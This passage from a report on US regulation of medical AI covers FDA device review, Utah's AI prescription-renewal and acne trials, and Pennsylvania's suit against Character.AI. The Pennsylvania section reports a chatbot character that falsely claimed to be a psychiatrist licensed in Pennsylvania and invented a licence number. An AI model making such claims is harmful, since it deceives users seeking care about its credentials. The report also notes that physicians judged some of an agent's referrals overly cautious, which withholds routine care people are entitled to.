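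The injury reports are less informative. Babic and colleagues, in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (2025), traced 943 reports for 823 AI devices that reached the market between 2010 and 2023. Nearly all of the reports concerned a handful of products, so either the other devices almost never hurt anyone or the injuries went unnoticed. The reports that are filed can also be inconclusive. Handley and colleagues read 429 reports about AI devices for a 2024 paper and could not tell in 148 of them whether the AI had contributed to the problem.

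Reuters described such a case in February 2026, involving TruDi, a navigation system for sinus surgery whose maker added AI in 2021. The FDA had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury before the change, and of at least 100 malfunctions and other adverse events afterwards. The company denied any causal connection. The reports alone cannot prove it wrong, because they don't show how many operations used the system or what would have happened without the AI.

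LumineticsCore's mistakes would be even harder to catch this way. The 31 patients in the example go home reassured, and most have no symptoms. If a specialist finds retinopathy two years later, it may have developed since the screening, and only someone who went back to the original pictures could tell whether it had. Nobody has an obvious reason to do that for one patient. If the number of missed cases per thousand rose from 31 to 60, a few scattered reports would not be enough to detect the increase.

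### Decision support and the January 2026 guidance

Many AI products for doctors never go through FDA review because of the 2016 exemption for software whose advice a professional can check independently, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains. The exemption can cover a program that reads a patient's notes and lists possible drug interactions for a doctor, but not software that analyses medical images. LumineticsCore does not qualify because it analyses images of the retina and its operator can't check its readings.

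In January 2026 the FDA loosened its guidance on this exemption. Under the 2022 version, a program that gave a doctor one specific recommendation, instead of a list of options, counted as a device. The agency now does not intend to enforce device rules against such a program if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

Autonomous software remains outside the exemption after the change because it has no professional to advise. But the guidance gives companies a strong incentive to have a physician approve each recommendation. A developer can avoid FDA review this way even if the physician approves hundreds a day and almost never disagrees, because the physician is nominally able to check each one.

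Some developers seem to be choosing products that avoid review. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a partner at the law firm Honigman, told MedTech Dive that many companies are staying with such products until the FDA clarifies what it will require for generative AI, because no one really wants to go first.

### The FDA's position on generative AI

Generative AI produces new text or images, and can answer the same question differently each time. According to MedTech Dive, the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 AI devices by September 2026, none of them generative. The agency also had no policy specific to generative devices. On August 18, 2026, it published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, with 26 questions and asked for comments by October 19. The paper states that it is not guidance and changes no policy. It leaves open whether the agency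 would need new legal powers to do what the paper describes.

The paper would rank devices by how independently they act and how much harm a wrong output could do. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) lists four levels of independence: giving information, directing someone to act, acting under a professional's supervision, and acting fully autonomously. An agent that books eye tests might be fully autonomous but still fairly low in risk, while one that adjusts insulin doses would be near the top on both scales. Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) adds that software for patients may need stricter controls than software for clinicians, because patients are less likely to recognise an error.

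The FDA is considering using a competence test modelled on how doctors qualify in its review of devices before sale. A device would first take standard benchmarks of clinical knowledge and safety. Its maker would then confirm the results in more realistic conditions, for example by running the device silently alongside clinicians or having it interview trained actors. Lenz thinks this is mostly ordinary device testing under new names. She says the FDA's models from medical training and practice include licensure, supervised practice and periodic re-evaluation, but she lists nothing like a medical board's investigation of a complaint.

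The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI* from RAPS, a professional society for people who work in regulation. In October 2026, the American Medical Association called for risk-based oversight that would protect patients while supporting responsible innovation. Few other commenters would object to that. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce also supports ranking devices by independence and consequences, but warns that a badly calibrated framework could delay patients' access and discourage investment.

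There is more disagreement about who should be responsible for errors. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing health care providers want the FDA to hold technology companies responsible for how generative devices perform. The groups argue that these companies are best placed to evaluate their own tools. IDx voluntarily took on much of this responsibility, but its test had only two possible answers and a measured error rate. A company that did the same for a general medical agent would be accepting liability for almost anything the agent might do.

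### An agent with open-ended tasks

LumineticsCore suits product oversight because IDx could state in a sentence what it was for. A maker can't do that for an agent that answers any message a patient sends to a clinic, because one patient asks about a rash, the next has chest pain and a third wants a sick note. If the maker gives the intended use as "primary care", the FDA has to review something close to the whole job of a family doctor. If the maker offers a general assistant and says nothing about medicine, the FDA may not consider it a device, even if millions of people ask it about their symptoms. The law firm Covington (2026) points out that the discussion paper does not help developers decide which generative functions are devices.

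Testing has a similar problem. Every patient in the IDx trial supplied the same four pictures, and the software could return only two diagnoses or report that it couldn't read them. A violinist's hands might shake from nerves, an overactive thyroid or her asthma inhaler, and a good clinician chooses each question based on the patient's last answer. No stored set of conversations can cover every way an interview might go. The FDA accepts that, for generative devices, "the range of possible inputs and outputs may be too large" for its usual testing to be practical, according to a passage quoted in RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (2026).

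Rare mistakes require even larger trials. To be 95 percent confident that an agent makes some dangerous error in fewer than one conversation in 10,000, a tester would need about 30,000 conversations without that error. The IDx trial had 819 usable patients. The tester would also need a way to decide which answers were wrong. The reading centre in Wisconsin did this for retinopathy, but much of primary care has nothing comparable. The FDA suggests using a panel of clinicians whose consensus reflects the standard of care, according to Digital Health Insights. That is reasonable where clinicians agree, but they disagree about many decisions in primary care.

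Research on medical agents has not yet filled the gap. *Agentic AI in medicine* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 557 studies of these agents and found that the evidence came mostly from public benchmarks, simulations, old records and small expert panels. Researchers looked less consistently at safety and at whether the agent reached its answer through a reliable process.

The FDA would also have to define exactly what it was authorising. IDx froze its software for the trial. Many medical agents run on a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that another company owns and may change without consulting the device maker. FDA slides on generative devices list this among the scientific difficulties. A maker could insist on a frozen copy of the model, and the FDA could probably make that a condition for a high-risk agent. The maker would then forgo improvements, including fixes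 for errors it already knew about. Even an agent with a frozen model can behave differently when someone connects it to a new drug database or changes its instructions.

The best answer for supporters of product approval is that the FDA could authorise particular tasks rather than a general agent. One such task might be renewing a blood pressure prescription for a stable adult with recent test results, and the agent would have to hand everything else to a person. Each task would then be more like LumineticsCore's task of reading four photographs. This seems workable for much of routine medicine, but the agent would have to recognise when a case falls outside its task, which is itself a clinical judgement. For example, a renewal request is no longer routine if the patient mentions in passing that she has been fainting.

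### Continuous monitoring

The FDA could also accept that no trial will find every problem and require the maker to monitor the agent after release. The discussion paper raises the possibility of accepting more uncertainty before sale in return for repeated benchmarking, clinicians' review of sampled cases and checks for declining performance. Monitoring may have to cover the foundation model as well as the maker's own software, according to Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI* (2026).

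Continuous monitoring would be much better than anything medical boards now do for errors that an agent repeats. An agent can keep a complete record of every conversation, while a board often has to reconstruct a consultation from brief notes and two people's memories. Reviewers could search a million transcripts for patients with asthma who received propranolol, and the maker could correct the fault everywhere within days, long before a board could finish a case against one doctor.

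The FDA may already have some of the power it needs, because the controls it sets in De Novo review can include postmarket surveillance. But Lenz thinks some of the monitoring ideas may require new authority. She also notes that the agency has previously said data gathered after sale can make up for uncertainty beforehand, but in her experience it has been reluctant to act on this. Monitoring also takes money and staff. 24x7 reported that when the FDA asked in 2025 how to measure AI devices in use, the American Hospital Association urged it to focus on higher-risk devices and address the lack of infrastructure and resources.

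Sampling can also miss rare mistakes, however carefully clinicians review each conversation. Suppose an agent handles a million conversations a year and makes a dangerous mistake in one of every 10,000, affecting 100 patients. If clinicians review 1,000 conversations chosen at random, they have about a one in ten chance of seeing even one of those mistakes. Software that screens every transcript would improve the odds if it could detect the mistake and did not miss the same things as the agent. Otherwise the people most likely to find the mistake are the patients it harms, and the FDA would need a way to take up their complaints individually.

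## Utah's trial of prescription renewals by AI

In Utah, an AI agent renews existing prescriptions for common long-term medicines. At first a physician had to approve every renewal, but the plan is for the agent to send most of them to the pharmacy on its own. Utah was the first state to approve such a programme. Doctronic, which built and runs the agent, must tell each patient how to complain to a state office that can end the company's permission to operate.

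### What the agreement waives

In 2024 Utah's legislature passed the Artificial Intelligence Policy Act, which created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in the state's Department of Commerce. The office can sign a regulatory mitigation agreement, a contract that waives or softens specified rules for one company's AI product during a supervised trial. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the agency that regulates the field must also sign. For medicine that is the Division of Professional Licensing, which administers and enforces the state's licensing laws. The office uses these trials to find out whether a rule should change for everyone.

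The directors of the two agencies and Doctronic's chief executive signed the agreement in October 2025. Patients began using the system in mid-December, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026), and the state announced the partnership on January 6, 2026. In the Utah Department of Commerce's press release, *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026), officials called Doctronic the first AI "to legally prescribe routine refills", and the senator who had sponsored the law said the partnership reinforced the principle of "doctor, not device".

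The contract, which the state published as the *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, is closer to the officials' description. In it, the Division promises not to enforce certain rules as long as Doctronic follows the agreed procedures. The Division will not treat the agent's renewals as unlicensed practice. It relaxes the telehealth rules, so the agent need not, for example, produce the medical record that a telehealth provider owes each patient. It also will not discipline a doctor for being the named prescriber on a renewal that the agent decided, if the doctor had no other role and no direct contact with the patient.

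That last promise is hard to reconcile with what the state tells the public. The office writes in its FAQ that a licensed physician's name appears on every renewal, so "there is an accountable practitioner behind every order", and that the licensing standards for these physicians are unchanged. Under the October 2025 agreement, however, a physician cannot be disciplined for only lending a name to the agent's renewals, though patients can still sue. A physician who reviews a renewal carelessly would seem to get no such protection, so reviewing renewals may be riskier for a physician than only lending a name.

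In exchange, Doctronic must report to the office every month how many renewals the agent accepted and refused, how often physicians agreed with it, and what patients complained about. Each report must include excerpts from a random sample of cases. Doctronic must also report any harm it learns of, though the agreement sets no deadline. If Doctronic fails to meet its obligations, the office can demand a plan to fix the problem.

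The office can also cancel the agreement at any time and for any reason, after which the Division could treat further renewals as unlicensed practice. This gives the office far more control than a medical board has over a doctor. In California, for example, a disciplinary case takes about three years, and the doctor can insist on a hearing. Doctronic's first term ran to October 2026, and the office can decide whether to extend a trial.

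The original agreement has no clause on insurance. The FAQ now states that companies must carry malpractice insurance covering AI errors or insure themselves. A self-insured company pays claims from its own funds, which may not protect patients much if the company is a start-up and runs out of money.

### From the pill bottle to the pharmacy

A renewal costs the patient $4, according to *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, an article on the trial by the law firm Dinsmore. The patient proves her identity through an outside service and photographs her pill bottle or an old label. The agent reads the drug and dose from the picture and compares them with the records of Surescripts, a network that tracks prescriptions. If Surescripts shows a newer prescription with a different dose, the case goes to a physician.

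Otherwise the agent interviews the patient. It asks why she takes the drug, whether it works, what else she takes, and whether she has had side effects, new illnesses or the blood tests the drug requires. Then it either sends the pharmacy a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a physician. It cannot start a drug or change a dose. The patient can ask for a physician at any point, and after a limited number of renewals she has to see a clinician in person or by telehealth. The pharmacist can see that the prescription came from an AI and refer it to a Doctronic physician.

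The original list had 192 drugs, none of them controlled substances. It included propranolol for anxiety, tremor and high blood pressure, so the violinist could have renewed her prescription through Doctronic once a doctor had started her on the drug. If she had developed asthma since then, the agent should have learned this from her answers and sent her to a physician. The trial has to establish whether the agent would do this reliably.

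Doctronic supported its proposal with a study of 500 urgent-care telehealth visits, in which its AI and the clinicians reached the same leading diagnosis in 81 percent of cases and matching treatment plans in 99.2 percent. Two of the study's authors are founders or executives of the company. Urgent care also differs from renewing prescriptions because it centers on diagnosis, whereas renewing a blood thinner that a patient has taken for years requires noticing what has changed.

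### The three phases

Doctronic's proposal, which forms part of the agreement, set out three phases. For the first 250 patients, a Utah-licensed physician would check each renewal before the pharmacy received it. For the next 1,000, the agent would send renewals directly to the pharmacy, and physicians would review every one afterwards. After that, physicians would review 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month.

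The office later lengthened the first phase. According to the FAQ, Doctronic must now fill 250 prescriptions in a medication group before that group can move to phase two. Previously, 250 prescriptions in total were enough for all groups to move. The office also has to approve the move.

The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure in each phase, including how often physicians agree with the agent, but sets no required results. The office could therefore keep the agent in a phase at 97 percent agreement or let it advance at 90 percent. That may be sensible in a first trial, when nobody knows what rate is normal, but outsiders cannot tell in advance what counts as passing.

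### What 250 correct renewals can prove

Suppose physicians review 250 renewals in one medication group and find no dangerous errors. If the agent's true rate of dangerous errors is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^250. That chance falls to 5 percent when p is about 1.2 percent, so with 95 percent confidence the true rate is no higher than about 1.2 percent. The rule of three approximates this upper limit as 3/n when no errors are found in n cases, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Here 3/250 is 1.2 percent, or about one renewal in 83.

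The table shows how often agents of different quality would get through with a clean record.

| True rate of dangerous errors | Chance of no errors in 250 cases | Chance of no errors in 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 0.6% | under 0.01% |
| 1 in 100 | 8% | under 0.01% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 78% | 37% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 98% | 90% |

Reviewing 250 cases will almost certainly expose a bad agent but is little help in telling a good agent from an excellent one, and that difference matters at scale. An agent that made one dangerous renewal in every 1,000 would pass phase one more than three times out of four, and if it handled 100,000 renewals a year, 100 of them would be dangerous.

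The 1.2 percent limit also applies to a whole group of drugs rather than to each drug. The original list sorts its drugs into nine classes, and Dinsmore describes the 250 as a count for each class. One class, for inflammation and pain, contains both prednisone, a steroid with serious long-term side effects, and chlorhexidine, a mouthwash ingredient for gum disease. If only 10 of the 250 renewals were for prednisone and all 10 were correct, the agent could still be wrong about prednisone up to 26 percent of the time. The old rule was much weaker because it spread 250 patients over 192 drugs, an average of fewer than two per drug.

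This assumes that the reviewing physician notices every error. If the violinist never mentions her new inhaler and the agent never asks, the physician may approve the agent's mistake. Physicians may also review AI output inattentively, which is a separate problem. The agent may also change after it passes. Doctronic's proposal describes using clinical outcomes to train the AI further, and the agreement does not require the count to restart when the company alters the system.

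Sampling in phase three would continue to produce evidence. If the agent made 10,000 renewals in a month and one in 1,000 was dangerous, a 5 percent sample would have about a 40 percent chance of including at least one dangerous renewal. Reviewers would probably find the problem within several months. Utah also requires the agent to get 250 renewals right in each class of drugs, which no medical board asks of a new doctor.

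### The first results

In May 2026 the state published results from the first five months, all from phase one. The agent recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The agent passed the other 28 percent of cases to a physician, TechTarget reported.

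Physicians judged 69 percent of these referrals appropriate and the rest too cautious, according to a summary of the state's review that Human Progress reposted. According to the same summary, at least one of two physicians agreed with the agent in 97 percent of the renewals it recommended. If the 91 percent figure is an average over both physicians, then both accepted the renewal in about 85 percent of cases, only one did in 12 percent, and neither did in 3 percent. The two physicians would thus have agreed with each other about 88 percent of the time, slightly less often than they agreed with the agent. This fits the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, slides for the medical board in which the office reported that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with one another.

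The 91 percent figure is better than it first appears, because some of the other 9 percent are cases on which reasonable doctors differ. The 3 percent of recommended renewals that neither physician would accept are more worrying. The agent would recommend about 720 renewals for every 1,000 requests, so about 22 would fall into this group, and in phase three most of them would go straight to the pharmacy.

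It is hard to judge how much harm Doctronic's disagreements with physicians would do. About three months after launch, the office wrote in a status report on its page *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that Doctronic had rated these disagreements as carrying no risk, minor risk or minor-to-moderate risk. Nobody had reported a serious safety incident. An outside security test found potential weaknesses under deliberate misuse, but the office judged that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely.

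These results are encouraging, but the test was weak because the sample was small, Doctronic's own physicians did the reviewing, and no patient had yet received a renewal without a physician's approval. The office has since started an independent review. Its status report also lacked solid evidence of benefits, because the office had scheduled most of those measurements for later phases.

Research elsewhere does not help much. There seems to have been only one prospective trial of autonomous prescribing. Researchers in China used a model called daGOAT to decide which patients should receive a drug to prevent the donor's immune cells from attacking their bodies after a blood stem cell transplant. The model made only this kind of decision, for patients whom doctors were already monitoring closely, whereas Doctronic's agent handles nearly 200 drugs for people at home, whose kidneys might deteriorate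 for months before anyone orders a test.

### The medical board asks for a suspension

Before any of these results came out, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) strongly recommended that the state suspend the trial immediately, pending further discussion. Eleven of the board's fourteen members signed the letter, dated April 20, 2026. They wrote that they had learned of the agreement only after the system was live.

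On clinical grounds, the board argued that a refill is a medical decision because each time someone has to consider whether the dose is still right, whether the drug still works and whether side effects or interactions have appeared. The members warned that without this review, patients may stay on outdated or inferior treatment for months or years.

The next day, in the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), the directors of the Division and the AI office refused to suspend the trial. They pointed out that a physician was still approving every renewal, that the agent's questions covered the points the board had raised, and that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch. They added that the board serves "in an advisory capacity". In a footnote, they complained that the board's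 members had written their letter outside a public meeting, contrary to the intent of the state's open-meetings law.

Physicians were still approving the renewals in April, so patients faced little extra risk and there was good reason not to stop the trial then. But the board's objection still applies to the later phases, in which the agent would renew prescriptions before any review or without one. The board also had the better case on consultation. Even Doctronic had written in its proposal that the state medical board could learn from the trial, and had promised to share results with it, yet the state launched the system without telling the board.

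The dispute also shows that the Division has authority over medical practice in Utah, even though the board has the clinical expertise. The Division's director had already signed the agreement with Doctronic, so the company had not evaded the state's supervisor of conduct.

The board later set up an AI working group, which meets regularly with the office and comments on proposals before approval. Slides from the State of Utah list the group's tasks as reviewing what each AI should be allowed to do, the evidence that it is competent, and how people will monitor it. They also list what the state lacks, including a standard way to report near misses and a clear line between a trial and ordinary use. The group makes recommendations to the board, which has only an advisory role. The office had asked the board for help with about 40 new proposals.

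### Health records and the small print

Critics had also objected that the agent can renew prescriptions without seeing a patient's full health record. Surescripts can show that a patient collected her pills in March, but not that a blood test in April found failing kidneys or that a hospital told her to stop taking the pills. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), dated May 6, the office accepted that such missing information matters most in chronic disease, which Doctronic's patients have.

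The office nevertheless decided not to require access to patients' records. By one estimate in the memorandum, about 22 percent of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, and they may be those who most need another way to renew a prescription. The office recommended that Doctronic urge patients, on their first or second visit, to share their records or have a free telehealth appointment. Patients could decline both, and Doctronic would ask them why.

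The office defended this partly by comparing the agent with ordinary practice. Emergency doctors and telehealth companies often prescribe without a full record, and clinicians covering for a colleague may approve a queue of refills with little review. A Utah pharmacist can dispense an emergency refill without the prescriber's permission. The comparison is a reasonable answer to the board's claim that every refill gets a careful reassessment. But an emergency refill covers 30 days or the amount last dispensed, and the pharmacist can see the customer. The office conceded that the comparison was "not a complete defense".

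The office also argued that the drug list already left out medicines that require routine laboratory monitoring. But later in the same memorandum, it proposed that Doctronic have recent test results on file before renewing the blood thinners apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, and that patients taking the diuretic chlorthalidone have a blood test within 30 days of the first refill. Patients on the blood thinners would also have to see a physician after about 90 days, or immediately if they had any sign of bleeding. The list was evidently less cautious than the office had claimed. The office also proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat. The FAQ confirms that flecainide has been removed, along with the headache medicine butalbital.

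The office also found that Doctronic's terms of service conflicted with the state's promise that patients would keep all their legal remedies. The terms stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice", disclaimed any doctor–patient relationship, and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was more. The office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals. A court might have refused to enforce such terms, but they could have discouraged an injured patient from suing.

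### State practice or federal device

Utah's theory is that renewing a prescription is the practice of medicine, which states regulate. Its waiver depends on this, because if renewal were not medical practice, there would be no unlicensed practice for the Division to excuse. Zach Boyd, the office's director, told Managed Healthcare Executive in March 2026 that Utah has "our scope of practice and our professional practice laws", and gave the refill trial as an example of their use. According to Doctronic's proposal, Utah has in recent years expanded prescribing authority to nurse practitioners, pharmacists, psychologists and physician assistants. On this view, the trial temporarily adds an AI agent to that list.

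Federal drug law partly supports the theory, because it requires a prescription from a practitioner "licensed by law" and leaves licensing to the states. But Utah has only agreed not to punish the agent for lacking a licence, and has not granted it one. This is probably why each renewal carries a physician's name even if the physician never sees the renewal. Without the name, a pharmacist might have no valid prescription to fill.

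The opposing view is that the agent is an unapproved medical device. Doctronic offers it for deciding whether patients should stay on a treatment, and the stem-cell rulings went against the idea that a state's definition of medical practice limits federal product law. In phase one, the company could try to invoke the 2016 exemption for advisory software. It could not do so in phase two, when the agent sends the prescription before anyone has checked it. The agent's federal status could therefore change because it performed well enough to enter phase two.

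The two theories are compatible. Utah accepts that its waiver does not change federal law, and the contract makes Doctronic responsible for obtaining any federal permission it needs.

The FDA has not intervened in Utah so far, and by July 2026 it had signalled that it did not plan to, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). This signal gives Doctronic less assurance than an authorisation would, because the agency can change its mind. Meanwhile, Utah is both reviewing the product and supervising its conduct. Its office and outside clinicians examined the drug list and the safety plan, which FDA reviewers would do for a device, and the office also monitors what the agent does to patients.

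### Psychiatric drugs and acne

Utah's second prescribing agreement, with Legion Health, covers psychiatric drugs. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* (2026) reported it on April 8, less than two weeks before the medical board's letter. Legion's agent can renew maintenance drugs such as SSRIs, a common type of antidepressant, but not antipsychotics, benzodiazepines or any controlled substance. A summary by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy lists conditions that require the agent to hand the patient to a clinician immediately, including suicidal thoughts, mania, pregnancy and severe side effects.

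Unlike Doctronic's agreement, this one sets numerical thresholds. Physicians review the first 250 requests before the prescriptions go out and must agree with the agent in more than 98 percent of them, which allows four disagreements. They review the next 1,000 after the prescriptions go out and must agree in more than 99 percent, which allows nine. After that, review continues with random monthly samples. Doctronic's 91 percent agreement rate would not have met the first threshold.

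Clear thresholds are an improvement, but these may be too strict. If Doctronic's reviewers agreed with each other only about 88 percent of the time, even an excellent human doctor might not meet them. Legion's agent might meet them if psychiatric renewals are more uniform, or if it passes every doubtful case to a clinician, which would be safe but would save less of the clinicians' time. Even an agent with only four disagreements in 250 cases could have a true disagreement rate of nearly 4 percent.

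In October 2026 Utah went beyond renewals. Vaidya (2026), in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*, reported three new trials that could eventually run without human review. In one, Nolla Health uses AI to diagnose acne and write the first prescription for it, whereas the renewal agents rely on a clinician having already made the diagnosis and chosen the drug.

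In the acne trial, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) binds Nolla to the oversight methods in its proposal, and the state's FAQ sets out three stages. At first, two independent Utah-licensed physicians must approve every prescription before it reaches a pharmacy. Nolla can then apply to move to weekly reviews after the fact, and later to monthly reviews of at least 10 percent of cases. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, described three stages of physician review, but the headline of TechSpot's *Utah will become first state to let AI examine patients* (2026) announced prescriptions "without direct human oversight". The headline describes what might happen in the later stages, when physicians would still check a share of the work.

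To leave the first stage, the agent has to agree with the physicians at least 95 percent of the time over hundreds of cases and never miss a "hard stop", a condition that should block the prescription, such as pregnancy, severe acne or being under 18. Hard stops may be rare, which would weaken this test. Among several hundred adults with mild acne, perhaps only a few will be pregnant, so a perfect record might be based on very few hard stops.

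The consequences of a mistake should be small, however, because the agent can prescribe only creams and gels that doctors consider low-risk. It may not prescribe pills, including isotretinoin, an acne drug that causes severe birth defects. The agreement also forbids Nolla from disclaiming liability in its user terms, which Doctronic had done in its own. If a patient suffers a severe adverse event, Nolla must report it within 24 hours, and physicians go back to checking every prescription.

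## Pennsylvania's case against a chatbot presented as a doctor

Pennsylvania has sued a chatbot company using its authority over medical licensing, the same kind of authority Utah used to let an AI agent renew prescriptions. On May 1, 2026, Pennsylvania's State Board of Medicine, part of its Department of State, asked the Commonwealth Court to stop Character Technologies from practising medicine without a licence. The California company runs Character.AI, where people chat with invented characters. The site has more than 20 million monthly users, who have created over 18 million characters. Governor Josh Shapiro's administration called the suit the first enforcement action of its kind announced by a governor.

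### What the chatbot told an investigator

The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) bases its case on one conversation. A state investigator in Harrisburg opened a free account, searched for "psychiatry" and found many characters. He chose one named Emilie, whose description read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." By mid-April the character had about 45,500 interactions with users.

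The investigator wrote that he had been feeling sad, empty, tired and unmotivated. The chatbot mentioned depression and asked if he wanted to book an assessment. He asked whether it could do the assessment itself, to see if medication might help. It replied, "Well technically, I could. It's within my remit as a Doctor."

It also told him that it had attended medical school at Imperial College London, had practised for seven years and was registered in Britain as a psychiatrist. When he asked about Pennsylvania, it said that it was licensed there too and had done "a stint in Philadelphia". It gave its licence number as PS306189, which is not a valid number for a Pennsylvania doctor.

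The state objects to the chatbot's claim to be a licensed psychiatrist. It does not allege that the chatbot gave bad advice or hurt anyone. Raising the possibility of depression with someone who reports those symptoms is roughly what a competent clinician would do.

### How a ban on unlicensed practice reaches a company

The board can't discipline Character Technologies because the company has no licence. But a medical practice act also binds people and companies without a licence. Pennsylvania's act forbids anyone but a medical doctor to practise medicine, purport to practise it, claim through a title such as "physician" to be authorised to practise it, or make that claim in some other way. The last two prohibitions make the false claim itself an offence. The law firm Cooley (2026) considers this a low threshold for a violation, because a platform can break the law without delivering any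 care.

The board has to ask a court for an order, but the act makes one fairly easy to get. The board need not show that the conduct injured anyone, and a court that finds unlawful practice must forbid it until the defendant obtains a licence. A company cannot obtain a medical licence, so the order against Character Technologies would be permanent. The complaint seeks only this order, not a fine or damages, though the act also allows other civil and criminal penalties. The governor's office says the state is also seeking a preliminary injunction, which would bind the company while the case continues.

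Suing over the claim to a licence also lets the state avoid the harder question of whether anyone can accuse AI of practising medicine, as opposed to repeating material from the internet. An Associated Press report carried by WTOP (2026) noted that the answer is unclear. The court may not need to decide that, because the chatbot gave a false licence number either way, but it does need to decide whether the company is responsible for what the chatbot wrote. Manatt Health's *Health AI Policy Tracker* (2026) describes the case as a test of whether an AI developer can become the regulated party. When Manatt Health updated the tracker in the summer, no court had ruled that the company broke the law, and there seems to have been no ruling since.

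An injunction is a more suitable remedy against Character Technologies than it would be against a company like Doctronic. Character Technologies could block its characters from posing as doctors and keep most of its business, but an order to stop practising medicine would end Doctronic's renewal service.

But the order would bind only one company. In June, *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI* (White, 2026) reported a test for which the news organisation Spotlight PA picked ten popular companion and role-playing chatbots. A reporter chose a ready-made doctor character, or created one by writing a description, then listed symptoms and asked for a diagnosis. Chatbots on five sites (Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI) claimed to hold Pennsylvania medical licences and gave false licence numbers.

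In February, Pennsylvania set up a form, a hotline and an email address for complaints about chatbots that may be practising a profession without a licence. It also set up a 12-person task force to evaluate the complaints. This resembles the process medical boards have for complaints about doctors. However, the task force can only look for breaches of existing law, and a chatbot that gives bad advice may not be breaking the law if it admits to being a chatbot.

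### The company's defence

Character Technologies says that its characters are fictional, created by users, and meant for entertainment. A spokesperson told Payne that every chat carries prominent disclaimers stating that the character is not a real person and that users should treat everything it says as fiction. According to the law firm Dechert, the company also argues that someone who knows a conversation is fictional cannot reasonably claim to have relied on it.

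The argument that Emilie is a fictional character has some force. Nobody charges an actor who plays a surgeon with unlicensed practice. "You are her patient" sounds like the opening of a role-play, and the investigator had created a character of his own to talk to Emilie. But an actor on television doesn't answer viewers' questions about their own symptoms. A depressed user might also start the conversation as a game and then ask a sincere question, and a chatbot insisting that it is licensed could undercut the disclaimer.

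The argument about reliance seems weaker. Reliance would matter if a patient sued for compensation, but the board need not prove that anyone believed the chatbot or was harmed by it. Cooley warns that disclaimers can even count against a company, as evidence that it knew the law.

The company may have a stronger defence in arguing that its users are responsible. Randi Seigel, a partner at the law firm Manatt, told Payne that the suit raises the question of how far a developer must police what users do with its product. If a user builds a character and calls it a psychiatrist, the company can say that the user made the false claim. But the company's model generated the licence number itself in reply to the investigator, and the state could argue that the company is responsible for that output, whoever wrote the character's description.

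### Why the chatbot may fall outside both systems

The claim that the characters are entertainment could also keep the chatbot outside FDA regulation. Whether software is a medical device depends largely on its intended use, and Character Technologies says it never intended a medical one. Rachel Sher, another partner at Manatt, told Payne that software offering only general wellness information is not a device. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, thinks many chatbots sold as wellness products might escape FDA oversight, but that it is hard to predict which ones without clearer guidance.

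A company cannot settle the matter just by denying a medical purpose. Cooley explains that the FDA can infer intended use from a product's design, its advertising and the circumstances of its distribution. In a 1992 case about surgeons' gloves, a federal court said a manufacturer could not rely only on its claim that it did not intend to sell a device. On this reasoning, a searchable character that presents itself as a psychiatrist and offers an assessment is evidence of a medical purpose, even with a disclaimer.

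The FDA would still have a harder case against Character.AI than against Doctronic, which openly offers its agent for renewing prescriptions. Character Technologies supplies a general tool for making characters, and a user may have supplied the medical purpose. The agency would have to decide whether the device was Emilie, the underlying model or the whole platform. Reviewing the whole platform for safety in psychiatry would make little sense if most of its characters have nothing to do with medicine.

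So far the FDA has not acted, and state attorneys general have done most of the enforcement against chatbot companies. Cooley attributes the FDA's inaction to timing and limited resources rather than a lack of authority. For now, product regulators might not review the chatbot because its maker denies that it has a medical purpose, and practice regulators have no licensed person to sanction. A suit over unlicensed practice partly fills this gap, but the court can only order the company to stop violating the act, and no one will have checked whether the chatbot's advice is good.

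### Title laws written for AI

Some states have made false claims easier to challenge by writing AI into their laws. California's AB 489, in force since January 2026, covers chatbots that impersonate licensed health professionals or otherwise mislead people about clinical credentials, according to the National Law Review's *‘Emilie’ Is Not a Psychiatrist* (2026). The law applies the state's existing bans on false professional titles to companies that develop or deploy AI, whether the title appears in an advertisement or in the software's output. The relevant licensing board enforces it, and each use of a forbidden term is a separate violation, with penalties set by the existing bans.

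If the Emilie character had claimed a California licence, the state's medical board could have relied on AB 489 without having to show that a title law written for people covers software. The company could still argue that a character labelled as fictional does not imply a licence. California has also ruled out licensing the software itself. A state advisory quoted by Alston & Bird (2026) says that only human professionals are licensed to practise medicine there and that corporations and other "artificial legal entities" may not practise it.

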